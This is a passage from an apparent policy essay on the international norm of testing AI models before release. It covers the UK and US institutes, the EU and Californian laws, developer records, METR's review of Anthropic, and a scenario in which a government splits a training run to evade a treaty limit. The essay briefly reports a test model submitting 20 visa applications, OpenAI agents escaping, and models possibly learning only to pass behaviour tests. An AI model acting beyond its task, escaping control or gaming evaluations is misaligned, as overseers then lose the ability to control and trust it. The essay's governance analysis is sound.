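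The White House had not released the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and soon received 132 pages of records. The AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus saw the records and found that they revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

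### Britain loses early access and gets it back

Britain's institute has no power to demand a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. Anthropic seemed to offer this freely until September 2026, when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to British testers first. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. Anthropic said that only a set of American organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to expand access.

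On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), an American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If that is right, the policy was either recent or loosely applied, since the institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release.

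On October 11 the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, announced that the institute would keep its early access. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan was careful when reporters asked whether the arrangement would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

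This episode is the closest thing to an experiment on whether companies have internalized outside testing. When the pressure on them changed, Anthropic appears to have changed its conduct to match. There is less evidence about OpenAI, which declined to comment. The companies therefore seem to give Britain access as a favor, when Washington allows it, more than out of a sense of duty. However, the White House was asking only for American tests to come first, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the companies would skip testing altogether.

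The reaction suggests that people had come to expect British testing, whereas three years earlier nobody would have noticed the gap. The institute's director publicly acknowledged it, reporters treated it as news, and a minister used political influence to close it. Brunnée and Toope would count these protests as part of what sustains a rule, although the American government does not seem to have admitted doing anything wrong.

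### From promises to law

Koh would look for a more durable form of the norm in statutes. Several now require some kind of testing or make companies report on it, but none in force requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by simulating attacks |
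| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Signers bring in independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety policy, follow it and summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California's, with faster reporting of incidents |
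| **Bills in Congress** | None passed | They vary, up to government approval before release |

The European law is the strongest. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply. Signers generally have to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the law and find its own way to show that it does.

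California's SB 53 takes a different approach by letting developers choose which tests to run. It requires any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns over $500 million a year to write its own safety policy, publish it and keep to it. When the developer releases a new model, it must also report how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law thus turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, which fits Koh's theory well. But the developer can lawfully drop a test it finds too slow by rewriting its policy, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

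In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and around the world. This is plausible, partly because so many of the leading developers are based in California and because New York's legislators revised their own act to resemble SB 53. But New York will require companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. The Trump administration has opposed state laws like these, and Congress could override them.

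Congress has passed no law on testing AI models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, described three main proposals in December 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest on testing, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That would turn the voluntary review of 2026 into the kind of licensing that Trump's order rules out, so the bill would probably become law only if Trump changed his mind or a new president took office.

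The White House has preferred promises to legal duties. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. A company should monitor its models' abilities during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of it. The accord is not legally binding, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

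The accord goes further on outside auditors than the Bletchley and Seoul pledges, which left them optional. However, the auditors' job is to check whether the company's controls work, not to test the model for dangerous abilities. An auditor might find that a company had followed its procedure perfectly and never ask whether the procedure would detect a model that could help design a virus.

Ten days later the administration moved a little closer to a binding rule. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's website. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then declared that companies must report and fix such incidents. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, notes that the task force named no penalty for companies that fail to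 comply. The duty applies only after an incident, so it supplements pre-deployment testing but doesn't require it.

### Chinese developers

China had a binding rule on pre-release testing before any Western country did. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithm with the authorities before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk for testers to look for, but most concern content, such as material that threatens the state, discriminates or infringes someone's rights. A model that avoids such material could pass and still explain how to make a nerve agent.

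The Chinese record is thinner on the dangers that Western institutes test for. Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments, and in December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic set of safety commitments that also mentions testing. DeepSeek published safety evaluations of its R1 model in September 2025, eight months after releasing it. None of the American testing agreements is with a Chinese company, so the American center has had to examine DeepSeek's models after their release. This is easy when models are open, as many Chinese models are, but by then anyone can download them and they cannot be recalled.

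### Counting tests

Nobody can properly measure how the share of major AI models tested before release has changed, which would be the obvious measure of the norm. CAISI reported more than 40 evaluations but didn't list the models, so its count can't be turned into a share. The public record became even less complete in 2026. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to* (2026) says that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

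Partial counts suggest that written safety policies are more common than evidence of substantive testing. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments were supposed to publish a safety policy by February 2025. By the end of that year, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded seven leading developers in the summer of 2025 and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantive tests for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks.

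The individual records below include agreements, published results and the best-known lapses.

| Developer | Outside access | Published results | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | US agreement since 2024, and regular British tests until September 2026 | Yes, including for Claude Opus 5.5 | Did not give Mythos 5.1 to Britain before release |
| **OpenAI** | US agreement since 2024 | Usually | Released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, and shortened some tests |
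| **Google DeepMind** | US agreement since May 2026 | Yes, including for Gemini 4 Argon | Published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late |
| **Microsoft** | US agreement since May 2026 | Little evidence either way | None as well known |
| **xAI** | US agreement since May 2026 | Late for Grok 4 | Missed its own 2025 deadline for a safety policy |
| **Meta** | Not part of the May 2026 agreements | Few on large-scale harm in 2025 | Refused to sign the EU code |
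| **Zhipu AI and DeepSeek** | No US agreement | Few on large-scale harm in 2025 | Zhipu had no published Seoul policy by the end of 2025 |

Five developers now have an agreement with the American government, up from none in 2023 and two in 2024. Access has clearly spread, but the number of agreements is a poor guide to how thorough the tests are. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, when it had allowed about six months for GPT-4. A company could test every model even as each test became less likely to find anything.

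Companies' responses to criticism also offer evidence about the norm. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-4.1 by saying that the model was not at the frontier and so did not need a separate safety report. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google replied that it was honoring them. Both companies disputed how the norm applied to them without denying that they had any duty to test. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider such disputes normal and even healthy. But they can also make the norm easy to avoid, because companies decide for themselves what counts as a frontier model.

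### Why developers test

A company has good commercial reasons to test a model even if no government asks it to. It needs to know what the product can do, customers want to know whether it is safe, and a model that hacks into someone else's system is bad for business. Most internal testing would therefore probably happen anyway, and in Koh's terms it is coincidence. To see whether companies also test for other reasons, we have to look at what each one did when testing went against its commercial interests.

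The best evidence that Anthropic has internalized the norm is its decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview. It found that the model had a dangerous ability and gave up sales because of it, before Trump's order existed. We'd expect this from a company whose leaders believe testing is right, and Anthropic had published a policy tying its safeguards to test results in September 2023, before Bletchley. But the limited release also brought Anthropic a great deal of attention and protected it from the blame it could have faced if criminals had used the model, so commercial interest could also explain the decision. Its treatment of the British institute is easier to explain by pressure from the US government, which had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

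OpenAI's record is more consistent with pressure to conform, because its standards openly depend on what others do. In April 2025 it revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment. Even with those conditions, the policy is closer to what Koh calls conformity than to obedience. OpenAI's willingness to sign each new pledge and its shorter tests in 2025 are also consistent with conformity, although competition for customers would explain the shorter tests just as well.

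Google's behavior looks similar. It has joined every major set of commitments and publishes its results, sometimes late. The delays suggest the people responsible for the release date had more influence than those responsible for the report. Google probably cares about its reputation, since it did eventually publish and defended its record when the parliamentarians complained.

xAI is a better case for material pressure. Elon Musk has warned about dangerous AI for more than a decade, so his company should have been easy to persuade, yet it published its policy and its report on Grok 4 late. It accepted government testing in May 2026, a month after the alarm over Mythos Preview, when it also had defense contracts to protect. Microsoft is a large federal supplier too and signed the same day. Neither company has explained its decision in enough detail to rule out other motives, and nobody has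 reported that the government threatened either of them.

Meta has signed pledges that required little of it but declined to sign the EU code, which would have required more, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. It then disclosed its own testing breach within days of Anthropic and OpenAI disclosing theirs, and joined the September accord. Meta appears to have followed its American competitors, but only as far as its commercial interests allowed.

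Coercion explains the Chinese developers' content tests, because a company can't legally offer its service to the public without them. The pledges on more dangerous abilities look more like acculturation. Zhipu signed the same document as Google and OpenAI in Seoul, which gave it standing as a serious international company, but it did not publish the policy the document called for. If Chinese regulators added tests for biological and cyber risks to the existing security assessment, most of these companies would have to run them whether or not they were convinced of the tests' value.

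## Could AI researchers, companies and safety institutes carry treaty rules into national practice?

Without a treaty, companies and governments have developed a practice of testing AI models, but they have dropped parts of it when it became inconvenient. A treaty would need people in each country who understood its rules well enough to defend them when they became inconvenient. The obvious candidates are academic researchers, company staff and the government safety institutes. Haas expects experts to influence governments when the experts share with each other values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim, as the ozone scientists did.

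### Where the researchers agree

Academic researchers do fairly well on shared values. Since 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior scientists from China and the West, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. But the dialogues attract people who are already worried about AI risk, so they are a poor guide to what the whole field thinks.

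In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better. In a 2025 survey of 111 experts by Severin Field, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal may seek power because power would help it achieve that goal. Many researchers therefore seem to share the worry without knowing one of the main arguments for it. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some researchers' views.

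The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the nearest thing to a common account of causes. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. China and other governments backed it, but the United States declined to. The contributors agree that AI can help people carry out cyberattacks and could help them make biological weapons. They disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of an AI system altogether. The escape of OpenAI's agents five months after the report's publication made that question less theoretical but did not settle it.

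The disagreement is partly about evidence. Testers can check whether a model could help make a weapon by giving it related tasks and scoring its answers. Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no comparable method exists for loss of control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behavior, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks the field lacks even a shared picture of what companies are doing about the risk, and needs one before anyone can write standards.

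AI researchers share a modest policy aim. In the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, more than 100 contributors from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research, such as better ways to assess risks and to control systems after release. They did not propose limits on AI development, whereas the ozone scientists had agreed on which chemicals governments should cut.

### When a rule costs the employer money

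Company staff know more about the newest models than anyone else, and some of them have a clearer policy aim. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Google and Meta staff also signed. But the signers asked only for the means to slow down and did not say when to use them. They also wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

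That pressure limits what employees can do about a rule that costs their employer money. Their leverage comes mainly from being hard to replace. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, about seven years later. The employees had won a company policy, which management could revoke on its own, much as a president can revoke an executive order.

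OpenAI's employees showed their power in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. But they were defending Altman and the company, and many were also waiting to sell their shares. If a treaty rule delayed a release, employees who believed in the rule would have a financial reason to oppose it.

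Employees who object on their own have some legal protection. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. A breach of a treaty's notification rule might not fall into either category, so a treaty would need its own protection for employees who report one.

Companies do sometimes accept a delay. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the 2026 incidents. These decisions came after public embarrassment, and each company could choose when to speed up again. An employee who argues for a delay has a stronger case if competitors must wait too, which a treaty could require but a voluntary policy cannot.

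### What the institutes have in common

The safety institutes do best on standards of evidence. Their international network met in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed its first best-practice guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, make results from different laboratories comparable, and draw out everything a model can do. Even on these standards, the members have to balance openness against security. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible but would withhold details that could help someone build a weapon.

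The safety institutes share no policy aim beyond better measurement, because each works for its own government. NIST (2026) wrote in February that the American center would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Haas would probably not count the institutes as an expert community, though members of such a community could work at them.

| Haas's test | Academic researchers | Company staff | Safety institutes |
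|---|---|---|---|
| **Values** | Broad concern about harm | Similar concern, alongside a financial stake | Public safety, as each government defines it |
| **Causes** | Agreement on misuse, division over loss of control | Probably much the same | No common position on loss of control |
| **Evidence** | Few agreed methods for loss of control | The most data, little of it shared | First joint guidance in 2026 |
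| **Policy aim** | More safety research | Tools for slowing down, for those who signed | Better measurement |

A treaty that required testing whether AI systems can help with biological weapons or hacking could therefore rely on a fair amount of expert agreement, but limits on how fast companies develop AI would have a smaller and more divided group of supporters.

### Who can fire the evaluator?

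Experts in government are useful to a treaty only if they can report results their superiors dislike. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, reported that officials at the American center, CAISSI, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The account relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously, but it fits an earlier report. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official had told The Information in October that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

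The White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some outsiders think the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money, but critics worry that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry.

The center was already weak. Its $10 million budget is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the center's parent institute, has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing. None of this proves that anyone has altered a finding, but the center publishes so little that outsiders would have trouble telling if someone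 had.

Britain's institute has more money, but British AI policy has its own conflicts of interest. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a senior role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public research agency that funds AI work. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked the government what safeguards it had put in place. Haas's theory depends on experts moving into official posts, but AI experts can also leave those posts to work for AI companies.

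### METR inside Anthropic

Private evaluators don't answer to a minister, but they need a company's permission to see its unreleased models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and says these companies have also given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Few evaluators could meet a strict standard of operational independence, because they rely on the company for access.

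METR has nevertheless criticized Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions.

In November it published two more reviews. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor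 of 2. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

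In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR made its own estimate of the speed-up and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR used its right to tell readers about the removal. It added that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another scientist who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

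A British parliamentary committee then asked for the full version. On December 4, 2026, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

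METR's criticism is good evidence that its judgment is independent. But readers have to take much of that judgment on trust, which falls short of Cotra's standard that other scientists should be able to read a report and form their own view. A treaty body that relied on such evaluators would have the same problem, and a rival government would be much less willing than most readers to trust an American nonprofit.

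### Reaching China

China's nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 around the time of the AI summit in Paris. It links existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank on information technology. So far it seems mainly to represent China in discussions with foreigners, and it has no known power to demand an unreleased model. Some members do their own technical work. The Shanghai laboratory, for example, has tested models for dangerous abilities and helped write a framework for managing the risks.

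China does not belong to the international network of institutes, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They founded it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025, the UK government announced that the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

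The forum with the best technical standards excludes China, one of the two countries an AI treaty most needs, and the scientific dialogues that include Chinese researchers have no official authority. Singapore may be able to help, since it belongs to that forum and hosted the conference behind the Singapore Consensus. Some Chinese participants in the dialogues also have high standing at home. Xi Jinping, for instance, wrote Andrew Yao a public letter of praise in 2024. But such standing matters only if the leader is ready to listen, as with Velikhov in the Soviet Union.

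Official contacts increased in the fall of 2026. Axios reported in September that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. An unwritten promise gives lawyers and campaigners no text to argue from, which leaves little basis for Koh's process. The incident channel is more promising, because officials who use it will have to decide together what counts as an incident.

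### A narrow reading of "training run"

The ABM dispute suggests a way to test these groups. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will allow a training run of more than 10²⁷ computing operations without notifying the other and letting a joint team review the safety plan. An American company working closely with its government wants to train a model with 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations. It divides the project into four stages of 9 × 10²⁶ operations each, saving the model after each stage and starting the next from the saved version. Government lawyers write a secret opinion that a "training run" is one uninterrupted computing job. On that reading, the project consists of four runs, each below the limit, so the United States does not have to notify China or allow a review.

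The lawyers' reading would leave the limit with no purpose, because any developer could escape it by stopping and restarting. The reading does have some support, since engineers often use the term for a single job and the drafters could have written "total computation used to train a model".

| Who might object | What they would know | Where they could object | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
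| **Company engineers** | That the four stages form one project | A manager or compliance office | They may never see the legal opinion, and they could lose their jobs or shares |
| **Company lawyers** | The project and probably the opinion | The company's board | The opinion protects their client |
| **The safety institute** | Possibly nothing | Its department or the treaty's commission | It receives no notice to examine |
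| **Legislators** | What officials or leakers tell them | Hearings, new laws | They can't question an opinion they haven't heard of |
| **Academic researchers** | Rumors, until the company releases the model | Articles, testimony | They can't prove how the company trained it |
| **The Chinese government** | Perhaps that a large data center is busy | The treaty's commission | It can't see how the computing divides into jobs |

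The objectors in 1985 had several advantages that they would lack in this scenario. The broad reading was public, Congress controlled the money for the tests, and Nunn could read the negotiating record. Here, a private company pays for its own training run, and legislators may not know that the most important document, a legal opinion, exists. The president's 2025 order on legal interpretation would also discourage lawyers elsewhere in the executive branch from issuing a rival opinion.

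The first warning would therefore probably have to come from inside the company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 people know enough to see the problem and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If the company tells only five people, the chance falls to 23 percent. Legal protection that raised each person's chance of reporting to 15 percent would bring it back up to 56 percent. In practice, colleagues may influence one another's decisions. But the calculation shows why a government that wants to escape a rule would restrict information, and how far protecting employees could make up for that.

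The same reading would face even fewer obstacles in Beijing. No Chinese legislator could hold a hostile hearing or force the release of a legal opinion, so any objection would have to come from a rival ministry or a scientist with access to the leadership. American officials know this, and they might resist strong domestic checks for fear of binding only their own side. They would have to rely on inspections for reassurance, because similar institutions in China could not provide it.

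### What a treaty would need

The scenario suggests provisions that would give the rule defenders. The most important is a national implementing law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that American courts can enforce a treaty as domestic law only if the treaty itself has that effect or Congress passes a statute to implement it. The statute should impose the duty on companies directly and count all the computation that went into a model, including earlier stages. It should also name someone who can go to court, because the legislators who sued over the ABM withdrawal lost without a ruling on their main argument. In China, regulators could add the duty to the security assessment that companies already have to pass.

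The law should also create compliance offices and protect the people in them. A company's compliance officer would have to sign off before a large training run started, and could take a disagreement straight to the regulator. The company would have to explain its reasons before dismissing that officer, not just afterward as the Pentagon must with its top military lawyers. The safety institute needs similar protection, including a fixed term for its director and a duty to send its objections to legislators. American constitutional law may limit how far Congress can protect such officials from removal by the president, so their right to report dissent could be more durable than their protection from dismissal.

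A government's interpretation of the treaty should have no effect until the government has sent it to its legislature and the treaty's commission. Companies then couldn't defend themselves with a secret opinion, the way American interrogators did with the torture memoranda. Governments could put sensitive details in an annex for legislators with security clearance. Byrne asked Anthropic for this kind of confidential access. Governments have a legal reason to accept this disclosure rule, because treaty law gives weight to later practice only when it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means, and hidden practice can't show that.

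Joint technical work could begin before any of this. Engineers often estimate the operations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside it, by the number of words or word pieces it learns from, and then by six. A model with 10¹¹ parameters that learns from 10¹³ word pieces takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. But the formula leaves out the operations many newer models use to generate millions of practice answers during training. American and Chinese engineers could each apply a proposed rule for counting operations to the same old, openly available model and compare their totals. This would reveal few secrets, and both countries would gain people who knew exactly what the rule meant and had helped to write it.

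Legislators need a regular occasion to question companies and safety institutes. In September 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions for a hearing on AI security, including whether the law should require testing before release. The committee also invited the British institute. If the companies and the institute had to report at a yearly hearing how they had counted their training runs, an odd definition of a training run would be harder to hide.

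### Is there time for habits to form?

A skeptic could accept all these provisions and still argue that AI is moving too fast for them to work. The ABM Treaty was eleven years old when officials planned SDI around its narrow reading in 1983. If AI progress has doubled in speed, the technology now changes as much in eleven years as it used to in twenty-two, and a training limit that drafters expected to suit it for two years would be out of date in one.

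METR's estimate strengthens this objection, though it is less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated speed-up at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyzed the results. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. But METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Even the lowest estimate does little to weaken the objection, because companies were already releasing new models every few months before the speed-up.

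Automation also reduces the number of people who could object. If AI systems do most of the work on a training run, fewer employees will know enough to see that four stages are really one project. A company could instruct its AI systems either to report breaches or not to report them.

The skeptic is probably right that, within a few years, few officials or engineers will come to believe in a limit on training runs as strongly as they believe in the ban on torture. Disagreement among researchers makes such conviction less likely. During those years, a treaty would have to depend mainly on inspection and penalties.

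Routines can form much faster. The alarm in Koh's seatbelt example worked from the first day, whatever the driver thought of the rule. The software that assigns work to a large computing cluster could block a job until someone entered a treaty registration number, and it could add up the model's earlier training. Engineers could build this before a treaty took effect. But an administrator could switch it off in an afternoon, so the regulator would need an automatic alert whenever that happened.
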